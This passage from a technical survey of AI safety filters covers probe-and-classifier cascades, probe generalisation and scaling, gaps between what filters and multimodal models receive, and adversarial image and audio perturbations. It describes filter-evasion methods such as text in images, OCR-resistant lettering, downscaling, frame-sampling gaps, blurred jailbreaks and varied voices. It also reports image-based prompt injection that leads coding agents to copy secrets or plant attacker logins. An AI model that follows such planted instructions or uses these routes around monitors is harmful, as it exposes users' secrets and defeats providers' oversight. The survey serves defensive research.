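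### Sending only doubtful cases to a larger model

The rolling-window probe missed fewer long attacks than Flash, while Flash was better at recognising a harmful request in an unfamiliar form. A cascade can use both. It has two thresholds, t₁ and t₂, and treats each prompt according to the probe's score S:

- if S is at or below t₁, the prompt passes
- if S is at or above t₂, the system flags it
- if S is between the two, the language model decides

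With the best thresholds, Kramár and colleagues' cascade had a lower overall error than either the probe or Flash alone, and it cost about one-fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt. The paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as about 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The error ranges of the three systems overlap, so the evidence for the saving is much stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Flash as the second stage cost more and did not improve accuracy at any level of spending.

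For long inputs, the share of requests that reach the second stage can greatly understate the cost. Suppose one request in 100 has a million tokens and the rest have 1,000. If the probe refers 5% of the short requests but half of the long ones, only about 5.5% of requests go to the language model, but they contain 46% of all the tokens. A probe that is often unsure about long inputs would therefore lose much of the saving. Dilution also affects the second stage. Flash Lite, the cheapest language model in the study, missed 55% of the long attacks, so it would be unreliable on the long inputs a probe referred to it.

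### Anthropic's cascade

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ also monitors the answer as the model writes it. Cunningham and colleagues reached the final design in two steps, and much of the reduction in compute came from finding out which stage used the most.

The first system used only the exchange classifier, which checked all traffic. In the first cascade, a small language model screened everything and sent about 10% of traffic to a larger one, based on Claude Haiku 4.5. This cascade used less than a fifth as much compute as the exchange classifier alone, but the small model accounted for about 77% of that compute because it still processed every token. In the second cascade, a linear probe replaced the small model.

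| System | Relative computing cost | Share of real traffic flagged | Serious vulnerabilities found | Red-teaming queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange classifier alone | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cascade starting with a small language model | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Cascade starting with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

Compute is measured relative to the older system with separate input and output filters, which is set at 100. The final figure of 3.5 follows almost exactly from the design. The second stage of the first cascade used 23% of that cascade's 27.8, or 6.4. The probe used almost no compute and sent 5.5% of traffic onward instead of 10%, which reduced the second stage's compute to 55% of 6.4, or 3.5.

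The final system uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier alone. A newer classifier and more efficient software cut the compute needed to run the second-stage model by a factor of about three. The cascade and the probe together account for the remaining factor of about 14.

Training a probe to monitor an unfinished answer is difficult because the labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange and a harmless one may start with the same words, and ordinary training would push the probe towards even odds on those words, although nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues solved this by averaging the scores over 16 tokens and turning the averages into training weights with a softmax, as attention does. Positions that look harmless in a harmful exchange then have almost no effect on training. In a harmless exchange, any high score has a large effect,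 which is appropriate because a single false alarm would cut off the answer.

The probe reads all the model's layers. On about 7,000 recorded attacks, it let through about 1.4% of harmful answers, nearly as good as the classifier based on Haiku 4.5. It also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did, but this matters less in a first stage that only passes flagged cases to the next stage.

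The final system doesn't let the second stage overrule the probe. It combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives +6 and the classifier gives −2, the combined score is still +2.4. Combining them works well because they make somewhat different mistakes. In tests on recorded attacks, the Haiku-based classifier's scores agreed less with the probe's than with another language model's. In the same tests, combining the probe with the classifier reduced successful attacks more than combining two language models.

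Anthropic measured the flag rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 starting in December 2025. During the test, the system could flag requests but not block them. If one request in 100,000 were harmful, at most 2% of the flags could be correct, but few legitimate users would notice the system.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no method that obtained detailed answers to all eight test questions. They found fewer vulnerabilities per query than in any other system tested. But if the final system were no more robust than the first cascade, they would still have had about a 50% chance of finding at most one vulnerability. The results support the claim that Anthropic cut the cost without losing much protection, but there is too little data to show that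 protection improved.

Like the earlier results for the exchange classifier, these provide little evidence about very long inputs. The Gemini study tested long inputs, but on a different subject, and it monitored only the prompt. No published test has run a cascade like Anthropic's on prompts near a million tokens.

### Do probes detect harm or only its wording?

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *False Sense of Security* that probes learn superficial patterns instead of harmful meaning. They trained probes on the last token's activations in models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were over 98% accurate on test examples from the same datasets as the training examples, but at most 44% accurate on harmful requests from other datasets, and in one case 0%. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original datasets.

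The researchers then replaced the harmful words in requests with harmless ones while keeping the grammar, so that a question about making a weapon might become one about making bread. The probes still classified 63% to 92% of these as harmful. When they rephrased these harmless sentences, the probes classified at least 83% of them as harmless. On a set of innocent questions with alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process, the probes wrongly flagged between 40% and 80%.

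The models themselves did much better than the probes. Three of them answered correctly at least 96% of the time when Wang and colleagues asked them directly whether a request was harmful. The models could evidently tell the difference, but the probes had not learned to use that ability.

The training data is a likely explanation. Each dataset supplied at most 500 examples. The harmful requests and the harmless instructions came from different collections with different styles, so a probe could separate them by phrasing alone. The probes for Gemini were trained on harder data, including harmless questions from security professionals that resemble attacks. On new questions of this kind, the rolling-window probe raised false alarms 6.7% of the time, compared with 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A probe that only recognised cybersecurity vocabulary would have flagged far more of them.

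He and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They tested a probe on text written in five ciphers and measured its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random harmful input higher than a random harmless one. Guessing would give 50%. When the model couldn't read the ciphers, the probe scored about 60%. After they trained the model to read them, the same probe reached up to 98.85% without retraining, although the characters looked nothing like the probe's training data. The probe must have used the meaning the model had decoded. It might still have relied on the decoded vocabulary, so the test rules out only the most superficial kind of pattern.

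The objection therefore applies strongly to probes with small or easily separated training sets, and less to those in the two large systems. It still applies to the latter because a probe that fully captured harmful intent wouldn't miss 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

### What larger models and more labels buy

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) measures how much a probe can improve with better data and larger models. Wu and Wei built new datasets for this because in many public ones the words alone reveal the label. Their examples come in pairs that differ only in the words that decide the label, so a probe can't separate them by their general phrasing. In one pair, a request about printing banknotes becomes harmless because the notes are stage money.

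They trained probes on 20 models from five families, with between 32 and a million labeled examples, and measured error as one minus AUROC. With enough labels, the error levelled off at a floor that depended on the size of the model. For the Qwen2.5 family, on a task that required telling true statements from false ones, the floor was

E(N) = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling of the model's size cuts the floor by about 14%, so halving it takes a model about 23 times as large. In the other families, the cut per doubling ranged from 7% to 24%.

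With fewer labels, the error is higher. If D is the number of labels, then

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × 3,400 / (3,400 + D·√N)

The error starts at 0.5, the same as random guessing, and approaches the floor as D grows. It falls faster for larger models. Getting halfway from 0.5 to the floor took 8,200 labels for the smallest model, which has 0.5 billion parameters, and 240 for the largest, which has 72 billion. The next table gives the errors the formula predicts.

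| Model size | 1,000 labels | 10,000 labels | 100,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 72 billion parameters | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

When a probe on the smaller model is trained on 10,000 labels, using ten times as many labels helps less than using a model ten times as large. A provider doesn't usually choose the size of its model to suit a probe, but its probes should improve as its models grow, at no extra cost for monitoring. A separate filter doesn't improve this way, because the provider would have to enlarge the filter itself.

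These laws are most useful for planning. When fitted to the smaller models in a family, they predicted the next larger model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. They also help in choosing a probe. On the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, a probe that read only the last token was better with fewer than about 9,100 labels, and one that read every token and every layer was better with more.

An error of 0.06 means that a random harmful example outscores a random harmless one 94% of the time. But a filter has to work at false positive rates of 0.1% or lower, and AUROC is a poor guide to performance there. The laws also don't include input length. The attention probe in the Gemini study missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones, and a larger model or more short examples might not have closed that gap.

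## When the filter and the model read an image or recording differently

A probe works on the model's own activations, so it has access to whatever the model takes from its input. A separate filter gets its own version of the input. With images and recordings, that version can lack content that the model receives, and the filter can't protect the model against that content.

Let x be the file that a user uploads, g(x) the data that reaches the model once the service has prepared the file, and f(x) the data that reaches the filter. The filter's verdict depends only on f(x). Suppose that for a harmful file x₁ and a harmless file x₂,

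f(x₁) = f(x₂), but g(x₁) ≠ g(x₂)

If a harmful file and a harmless one produce identical input to the filter, it must classify both the same way, so it either misses the harmful one or wrongly flags the harmless one. Better training can't fix this. The filter's data must preserve every difference that bears on harm, though it needn't match the model's data exactly. Even with those differences preserved, the filter may interpret the data less well than the model does, and in that case a better filter would help.

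### The same problem in ordinary software

A parser is the part of a program that interprets a file format. *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, by Ali and Smith, collects cases in which two parsers interpret the same input differently, although each may seem free of bugs on its own. In one case, Android used one parser to verify an app package and another to extract its files. The verifying parser misread a large length value as a negative number and so began reading in the wrong place. An attacker could therefore build a package in which the first parser verified harmless data while the second extracted malicious data.

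Such disagreements are common. *My ZIP isn't your ZIP* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 parsers for ZIP, a format that also serves as the container for office documents. Almost every pair of parsers read some files differently. The researchers could use these differences to get past secure email gateways, which scan attachments before delivery, much as a filter checks input before it reaches a model.

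Two neural networks can differ far more in how they interpret a photograph or recording than two parsers can in how they read a ZIP file. ZIP has a written specification, although an imprecise one, while no specification determines what a photograph or recording means.

### Text in pictures

The largest mismatch occurs when a text-only filter protects a model that accepts images. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, measured its effect by sending 100 harmful requests as ordinary text, then as pictures of the same words in plain lettering. The filter WildGuard blocked all 100 text versions and Llama Guard 3 blocked 81, but neither blocked any of the pictures. GuardReasoner-VL, a filter that also accepts images, blocked 99 of the requests in each form.

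The two text-only filters also passed all 200 harmless requests that the researchers turned into pictures. They passed every picture because they did not receive the images.

The resulting harm depends on the main model. Pixtral 12B, which seldom refuses such requests, gave harmful answers to 60% of the pictures with no filter, 59% and 61% with the two text-only filters, and 2% with the multimodal one. A more cautious model can hide a filter's failure. With InternVL3-8B as the main model, users would have received refusals for all 100 pictures with the multimodal filter and for 91 with a text-only filter. The multimodal filter produced 99 of the 100 refusals, but all 91 refusals in the text-only case came from the model itself. A provider that tracked only the overall refusal rate would wrongly attribute those refusals to the text-only filter.

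In July 2026, two reports described the same weakness in AI tools that write and review software. The ASSET Research Group, an academic team, hid instructions in an image within a proposed change to a software project. According to Cyber Security News' *New Ghostcommit Attack Hides Malicious Prompts in Images to Exploit AI Agents*, AI reviewers immediately flagged a plain-text instruction to steal secrets. The team used the image to get the instructions past these reviewers, so that a coding agent would later follow them and copy secrets into the code.

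Malwarebytes, which sells security software, adds in *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) that the coding tool mattered more than the model. Claude Sonnet followed the instructions in Cursor and Antigravity but refused in Anthropic's Claude Code, as did every other model the team tried there. A tool decides which files to load and which to trust, so it can increase or reduce the risk from instructions that a filter misses.

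The other report came from DeepKeep (2026), which sells AI security products. In its demonstration, a developer asked for a simple information page, and instructions in a repository image caused the model to add a login system with administrator access for the attacker. DeepKeep lists four OpenAI and Anthropic models as susceptible but gives no success rates. Both reports are demonstrations, so they show that the weakness exists in working tools but not how often attacks succeed.

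### Text that character recognition misses

One remedy is to use optical character recognition (OCR) software to turn lettering in a picture into text, which a text filter can then check. This works only if the OCR software can read everything that the model can. In a test on generated pictures, *TYPO* (2026) found that 9% of those with ordinary lettering got past OCR and a text filter, as did 81% of those with the most effective unusual lettering. DeepKeep likewise reports that distorted text got past OCR scanning but the models could still read it.

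The difference probably comes partly from context. OCR software may recognise each letter or word mainly by its shape, while a language model can also guess it from the surrounding words. Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, tested how much DeepSeek-OCR, a model for reading documents, depends on such guesses by replacing meaningful text with text that made little sense. Its accuracy fell from about 90% to 20%, while conventional OCR systems lost much less accuracy. The two kinds of system therefore fail on different inputs, so a filter that relies on one may not get the same text as the other.

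### Shrunken images, skipped frames and missing sounds

Services often shrink large images before passing them to the model, so a filter that checks the original checks a different picture from the one the model receives. Shrinking blends neighbouring pixels, and *Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) and *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) both describe attacks that use this to make words readable only in the smaller version. Compressing, cropping or otherwise changing the file after the filter checks it creates a similar risk.

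Video adds a choice of frames. Suppose that the model and the filter each receive one frame per second, Google's default rate for Gemini, but the filter's sampling starts half a second later. They then have no frames in common. Text that appears for a tenth of a second has about a 10% chance of being in the model's sample. If the filter's timing is independent of the model's, the chance that the text reaches the model but not the filter is

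0.1 × 0.9 = 9%

An attacker who knew the sampling times wouldn't need luck.

An audio filter may receive only a transcript, which lacks most background sounds and the tone that can determine whether a sentence is a threat or a joke. Transcription software may also leave out a second, quieter voice, in which case a text filter can't detect any instructions that voice gives the model. There is little research on audio and video, so the size of these gaps is far less certain than their existence.

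### Storing long text as images

Some systems turn text into images because an image can hold a page in fewer tokens than the text itself. *DeepSeek-OCR* (Wei, Sun and Li, 2025) describes one such system. Its encoder cuts an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels into 4,096 patches and compares each with its neighbours. A compressor then reduces the resulting 4,096 vectors to 256. A second network relates these to one another across the whole page, and a language model reconstructs the text from them.

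The compression ratio is the number of text tokens divided by the number of image tokens. Wei and colleagues measured how accurately the model could reproduce 100 English pages at two smaller image sizes, which take 64 and 100 tokens.

| Text tokens on the page | Compression with 100 image tokens | Precision | Compression with 64 image tokens | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600–700 | 6.7× | 98.5% | 10.5× | 96.5% |
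| 900–1,000 | 9.7× | 96.8% | 15.1× | 85.9% |
| 1,200–1,300 | 12.6× | 87.1% | 19.7× | 59.1% |

The last row covers only four pages. *Glyph* (2025) applies the same idea to general long-context tasks and reports a lower average compression of 3.3 times on one benchmark, with a maximum of about 5. A million-token window would hold about 3.3 million tokens of text at that average, and 10 million at tenfold compression. However, Liang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-OCR broke down completely at around 10,000 text tokens, so such lengths are still hypothetical for that model.

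A filter that accepts only text cannot read images of text. If the service creates the images itself, it can run the filter on the original text first. This works well, but it gives up some of the compute that compression saves. At tenfold compression, the filter has to process ten tokens for each one that the main model processes. If the filter uses a tenth as much compute per token, checking the input takes as much compute as having the main model read it. When a user or a web page supplies text that is already an image, the service has no original text to check.

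Compression also affects probes. The rolling-window probe averages scores over about ten neighbouring tokens. At tenfold compression, ten image tokens would represent about 100 tokens of text. A harmful passage of 50 text tokens would take up five image tokens, or half the window, so the harmless text around it would lower the average score.

### Blurred requests and weaker refusals

Song, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak*, tested how image quality affects a model's own refusals. They rendered 770 harmful requests, written as role-play, as images at 15 to 300 dots per inch. At 30 or below, the models could read almost nothing, so they gave no harmful answers. At 200 and above, they could read nearly everything and gave harmful answers about as rarely as they did for plain text.

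In between, the models could read most of the text but refused much less. The table gives the results at each model's worst resolution, in percent.

| Model | Harmful answers to plain text | Harmful answers to images | Characters read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 43 | 92 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13 | 33 | 85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48 | 58 | 98 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 35 | 70 | 97 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking | 37 | 86 | 95 |

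Choosing the worst resolution overstates the typical effect. But with 770 requests, chance would change a rate by only a few percentage points, so it can't explain rises of 30 or 40 points.

Song and colleagues suggest that deciphering blurred text leaves the model less capacity to judge whether the request is harmful. To test this, they trained probes on plain text and applied them to images. The probes detected harm in sharp images from the model's early layers, but in blurred images only from deeper layers. This result fits their explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, which is that safety training probably contained few blurred images, so the model has not learned to refuse them. The probes were also trained on only 240 texts, so Wang and colleagues' objection that such probes may learn superficial patterns applies here.

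These results matter for a proposal by Wei and colleagues to store a conversation's history as images and shrink the older ones step by step, so that the model gradually forgets them. A request that the model would have refused when its image was sharp might pass through the range where the model is least likely to refuse. Nobody seems to have tested this on such a system.

### Planted instructions in page images

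Turning text into images can have the opposite effect on indirect prompt injection. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in 191 documents and gave each one to six models, once as text and once as page images. One kind of instruction was to add a marker after the answer, and another was to replace the answer with a fixed phrase. The table shows how often five of the models followed the instructions, in percent.

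| Model | Added marker, text | Added marker, images | Replaced answer, text | Replaced answer, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74 | 5 | 99 | 78 |
| GPT-5-nano | 78 | 0 | 30 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94 | 47 | 31 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 65 | 0.6 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

Images gave real protection on average, but how much depended on the model, the instruction and how many variants the attacker could try. When an attacker could try up to eight prepared variants, most of the protection against added markers disappeared for Qwen and Gemini, though not for GPT-5-nano. Larger lettering and higher resolution each raised Qwen's rate of replaced answers by more than 25 percentage points.

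On ordinary questions, the models' accuracy with images was between 93% and 102% of their accuracy with text. But on questions that required combining two passages, Qwen's accuracy with images was 62% of its accuracy with text. GPT-5-nano lost about a tenth, and four other models lost little or nothing.

Poor legibility doesn't fully explain the protection, because the models could often transcribe and identify instructions in images that they didn't follow. Lower image quality seems to make a model less likely to obey a planted instruction but more likely to obey a harmful request from the user. These findings are compatible because a planted instruction competes with the user's question, and a small loss of influence may be enough for the model to answer the question instead. A harmful request is itself the user's question, so the model's only alternative is to refuse. A service that stores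 documents as low-resolution images could therefore become somewhat safer against instructions planted by third parties but somewhat less safe against harmful requests from its own users.

### Giving the filter the model's input

The most direct defence is to prepare the file once and send the result to both the filter and the model. This removes mismatches caused by shrinking, cropping and frame sampling. It needs little extra computing, but the filter can't start until the preparation is finished. Only whoever prepares the file for the model can use this defence. A company that uses a model through someone else's service can filter the upload itself, but usually can't inspect the version the service makes from it.

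The prepared input may also consist of several pictures. For very large pages, DeepSeek-OCR uses one view of the whole page and two to nine enlarged sections. A filter that checked only the whole-page view could miss small print that the model reads in a section. When the model chooses which parts of a video to load, as in Google's agentic mode, the filter has to check each part as it loads, which can interrupt the work many times.

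Even when the filter receives the same data as the model, it has to interpret that data as well as the model does. GuardReasoner-VL, a multimodal filter, did so for plainly written requests, but Zhang and colleagues didn't vary the lettering in that test. A multimodal filter also takes more computation than a text filter, since a 7-billion-parameter model has to process every image again. Checking images will also produce false alarms on some of them. Zhang and colleagues' two sets of harmless requests gave estimates of the false alarm rate that differed by a factor of six, too far apart for a provider to use in planning.

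Reusing the main model's encoder, or running a probe on its activations, avoids most of the extra computation and comes closest to giving the filter the model's own reading. Song and colleagues' results suggest that such a probe should include the deeper layers and be trained on blurred images as well as text. This approach requires access to the model's internals, and it gives the filter and the model a common weakness. Jain and colleagues point out that encoders often inherit the vulnerabilities of the networks they come from, so an adversarial perturbation that misleads the encoder may mislead both the model and the filter.

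### Transcribing the input and checking it again

A service can have the main model, rather than separate OCR software, transcribe an image. The model then judges whether the transcript is harmful before it answers. Song and colleagues propose this sequence for blurred requests and report that it restores much of the lost protection. It suits the problem because the models could transcribe most of those requests when asked.

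The delay is considerable for long documents. DeepSeek-OCR can process about 200,000 pages a day on one high-end processor, or about 2.3 pages a second. At that rate, a 300-page PDF takes over two minutes before the model can start to answer. More processors shorten the wait but don't reduce the total computing. If the images were used to save tokens, writing the text out again loses most of the saving.

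Liu and colleagues found that Qwen followed planted instructions far more often when it read transcripts of the pages than when it read the pages themselves. A service should therefore give the transcript to the filter but not to the main model.

Descriptions of pictures are less reliable than transcripts of lettering. Zhang and colleagues tested ECSO, a defence in which the model judges its first answer and, if necessary, describes the image in words and answers again from the description. The test requests were in encoded text next to an unrelated picture. Across four combinations of model and encoding, the defence changed the attack success rate by −2, −7, −1 and +4 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant. The rate fell by 8 to 38 points when the researchers gave the defence the unencoded request, but no real defender would have that, so publishing a result obtained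 this way would greatly overstate how well the defence works.

The test shows that describing one part of an input doesn't help when the harm is in another part, but it doesn't show how well ECSO handles harm in the picture itself. Any conversion to words also loses information, so a caption may leave out the one detail that makes a photograph dangerous.

### Showing the user what the model received

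A service can also let the user see the shrunken image, the sampled frames or the transcript. This takes little effort and can help against planted instructions, but not against jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker.

A person and a program can interpret the same display differently, just as two parsers can interpret the same file differently. One of Ali and Smith's examples is a 2003 fault in Internet Explorer that displayed a trusted site's address while loading a malicious site. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a current equivalent on GitHub, a code-sharing site, where a page can hide text from human readers but most agents still receive it in the underlying file.

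Showing people the exact image helps them notice words that appear only after shrinking, but not words too faint for them to see. *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models* (2025) reports that most of the models tested could read text nearly invisible to people. A transcript made by the model would show this text, but with the delay described above.

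Length is the greater obstacle. Someone who uploads a 90-minute lecture and a 300-page PDF usually wants to avoid going through them, and won't check 5,400 video frames for a stray instruction. The service could show only the passages its filter flags, but then the user wouldn't see any instruction the filter missed.

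## Small changes to images and sound that alter a model's behaviour

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image or recording, computed to alter what a model does with it. An altered photograph usually looks the same to a person, but the model might describe a different scene, write text that the attacker chose, or answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Giving the filter and the model the same prepared file doesn't help against such a change, because the attacker has computed it to mislead the networks that interpret the file.

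Jain and colleagues write the altered input as x + δ, where x is the original and δ is the list of changes, one for each value in the file. Two common ways to keep δ small are to limit the change to any single value and to limit the length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A change can be tiny by the first measure and large by the second, which is a serious problem for one of the main defences.

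### Why images and sound are easier to alter than text

An attacker can alter text only by replacing whole tokens, and must search a huge number of combinations to find one that works. But an image is made of brightness values, and each can be raised or lowered slightly. Anyone who has the model's weights can compute a gradient, which shows how a slight change in each value would affect the model's output, for all the values at once.

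Images also have a great many values. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colours has 150,528. Suppose that a simple linear model multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results, that the weights have an average size of 0.01, and that brightness runs from 0 to 1. A change of 8/255, or about 3% of the range, is hard to see. If every value changes by this much in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by

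150,528 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 47

With only 100 values, the same change would raise the score by 0.03. Random noise of the same size has little effect even on the full picture, because the increases and decreases mostly cancel out. If every weight has a size of exactly 0.01, the typical shift is

√150,528 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.12

The computed change is therefore almost 400 times as effective as random noise that looks much the same. Real models aren't linear, but they often behave roughly linearly for changes this small.

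The same reasoning applies to sound. Speech models commonly use 16,000 samples a second, so ten seconds of speech has 160,000 values.

### From image classifiers to language models

Researchers described adversarial perturbations in image classifiers in 2013 and 2014 and then proposed many defences. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports that stronger attacks later broke most of these defences.

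In 2023, Qi and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues independently showed that altered images could also defeat the safety training of language models that accept images. Both teams had access to the weights of the models they attacked. Someone with the weights can usually remove a model's refusals by retraining it, so a jailbreak image adds little to what they can already do with their own copy. Such an image matters more when someone else runs the model, or when a third party plants it for a user's model to read.

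### Do the attacks carry over to other models?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models private, so an outsider can't compute gradients for them. The outsider can only use public models to compute an image and hope it transfers, meaning it also works on a model it wasn't made for.

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) used more than 40 public models to test whether images made to jailbreak one model also jailbreak others. The images always jailbroke the model they were made for but had little or no effect on any other, even one with the same image encoder or the same language model. Images made for eight models at once jailbroke all eight and none outside the group.

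The exceptions were close relatives of the attacked model. The researchers used another language model to rate how harmful and useful the answers were. The rating was about 87.5% on the attacked model. It rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60% on three versions built from the same parts but trained on additional data. Images made for eight close relatives of a model worked almost as well on that model as a direct attack, except when its training had followed a different sequence of stages. A company that lightly retrains a public model and keeps the result private may therefore still be exposed.

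Text jailbreaks transfer much more readily. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer an explanation based on two networks that give the same output for every input but represent the input differently inside. A change to the input must affect both equally. A change to the first network's internal vector may do nothing useful in the second, where the same direction has another meaning. If the second network's vectors are a random rotation of the first's, the effect is as likely to reverse as to persist, and its average size, as a share of the original effect, is about

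√(2 / (π·H))

where H is the number of values in the vector. For H = 4,096, that is 1.2%.

Gupta and colleagues argue that an image acts on a language model much like a change to its internal vectors. In the models they tested, a small network called an adapter converts the image encoder's output into vectors for the language model, and each model's adapter does this differently. Attacks that altered the image did not transfer between models, but attacks that altered the vectors after the adapter did. This supports their explanation, but the proof doesn't cover images. Two models that gave the same output for every image would be equally vulnerable to any altered image, so the failure to transfer also shows that real models respond differently to unusual images. Gupta and colleagues warn that transfer could become easier if larger models converge on similar internal representations.

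### What transfers to closed models

Newer attacks do transfer to closed models, but they have a different aim, which is to make the model mistake one picture for another. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% on three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, with 1,000 pairs of pictures per model. The best earlier method averaged 45.2% on the same models, so a low published rate may only mean that attackers haven't yet found a better method.

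Newer models aren't consistently more robust. In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), the attack success rate was 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. But in tests where models judged whether a picture and a text matched, *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found the GPT-5 series more robust than GPT-4.1.

Perturbations that make a model misread an image probably transfer between models better than those that jailbreak it, because less of the model has to fail. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found that perturbations do most of their damage in the image encoder, before the language model is involved. Encoders from different companies have to learn much the same relation between pictures and their contents. To jailbreak a model, a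 perturbation must also have a particular effect after it passes through the adapter and the language model.

For closed models, then, there is good evidence that altered images can cause misreadings. This could still be serious, for example if a model that screens uploads classifies a forbidden picture as harmless. There is much less evidence that an altered image alone can jailbreak a closed model, but perturbations may help other attacks, as in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues with harmful image examples. Schaeffer and colleagues also stress that their failure doesn't prove transfer is impossible, and their models are now more than two years old.

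### Sound

*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies in which inaudible or barely noticeable changes to a recording got past a model's safety training. Some of these studies report that the attacks transfer better between models, but nobody seems to have tested transfer between audio models on the scale of Schaeffer and colleagues' work, so it is uncertain how far the threat extends to closed audio models.

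Their own experiments show that an attacker may not need gradients. The researchers gave ten public models 100 harmful requests as speech. The models complied with 7% of plain requests. When the researchers varied the voice's language, accent, emotion, age, gender and speed, and counted a request as successful if any version worked, the rate rose to 46%. The table shows how two defences performed, in percent.

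| Defence | Text jailbreak read aloud | Varied voice | Edited signal, such as pitch or echo | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 46 | 22 | 17 |
| VoiceShield, an audio filter | 0.4 | 44 | 19 | 31 |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 7 | 10 | 2 | 46 |

VoiceShield stopped nearly all the spoken text jailbreaks but had little effect on the attacks that used varied voices. The safety instructions worked against all three kinds of attack, but with them the models refused almost half of the harmless requests. That share would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the harmless requests in this benchmark are about similar subjects to the harmful ones. Even so, both defences have false positive rates far too high for a large service.

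### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds altered inputs to the training data, with the correct answers. For each example, the developer computes the small change that does the most damage to the current model, then adjusts the model to do better on the result. In symbols, it chooses the model's parameters θ to minimise

average over examples of: max loss(x + δ; θ), where no value in δ exceeds ε in size

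The model changes as it trains, so the developer must keep computing new perturbations. If each perturbation takes three steps to compute, as in Malik and colleagues' main experiments, training requires roughly four times as many passes through the model as ordinary training.

The tests used LLaVA, a public model with 7 billion parameters, and four sets of questions about images. The attacker had full access to the model and could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

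| Version of the model | Unaltered images | Simpler attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encoder | 54.6 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Ordinary encoder, rest of model adversarially trained | 36.6 | 5.9 | 0 |
| FARE, an ordinary encoder hardened afterwards | 48.5 | 25.9 | 14.2 |
| Encoder hardened from the start on images and text | 51.9 | 32.5 | 25.9 |
| The same encoder, rest of model also adversarially trained | 49.4 | 34.0 | 30.2 |

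Adversarial training made the model worse when it still had an ordinary encoder, presumably because the language model can't recover information that the encoder has distorted. The best version started with an encoder adversarially trained on a large collection of images and captions. Its accuracy under the strongest attack was 30.2% instead of zero, but its accuracy on unaltered images fell by about 5 percentage points, and attacks still reduced its accuracy by almost two-fifths.

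The loss on ordinary images was uneven. Accuracy fell from 42.9% to 36.3% on questions that require reading text in a picture, so a service that mostly handles scanned documents would lose more than the average. The hardened encoder also made the model more sensitive to poor contrast. Between the mildest and most severe reduction in contrast, the score for captions fell by 95% with the hardened encoder, compared with 31% for the original model. Fog had a similar but smaller effect, although the hardened encoder handled image compression better than the original.

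Robustness to misreading also gave some protection against jailbreaks. The researchers paired altered images with harmful prompts and counted the toxic replies. When each pixel value could change by at most 16/255, the original model gave 573 toxic replies and the best version gave 196. At a limit of 128/255, which allows drastic changes to a picture, the counts were 541 and 261. None of the training had used jailbreaks, so training on them might reduce the number further.

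These results are for one small model with public weights. They don't show what drawbacks the same protection would have on a leading model, or whether any of the companies use it. Such tests also can't prove a model safe, because a better attack may succeed where the tested ones failed.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing offers a mathematical guarantee instead. The defender makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, classifies them all and takes the most common label. An attacker who shifts the original input shifts all the noisy copies by the same amount. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new distributions of copies mostly overlap, so the most common label can't change.

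Cohen and colleagues proved exactly how large a shift is safe. Let p₁ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common verdict and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. No change shorter than

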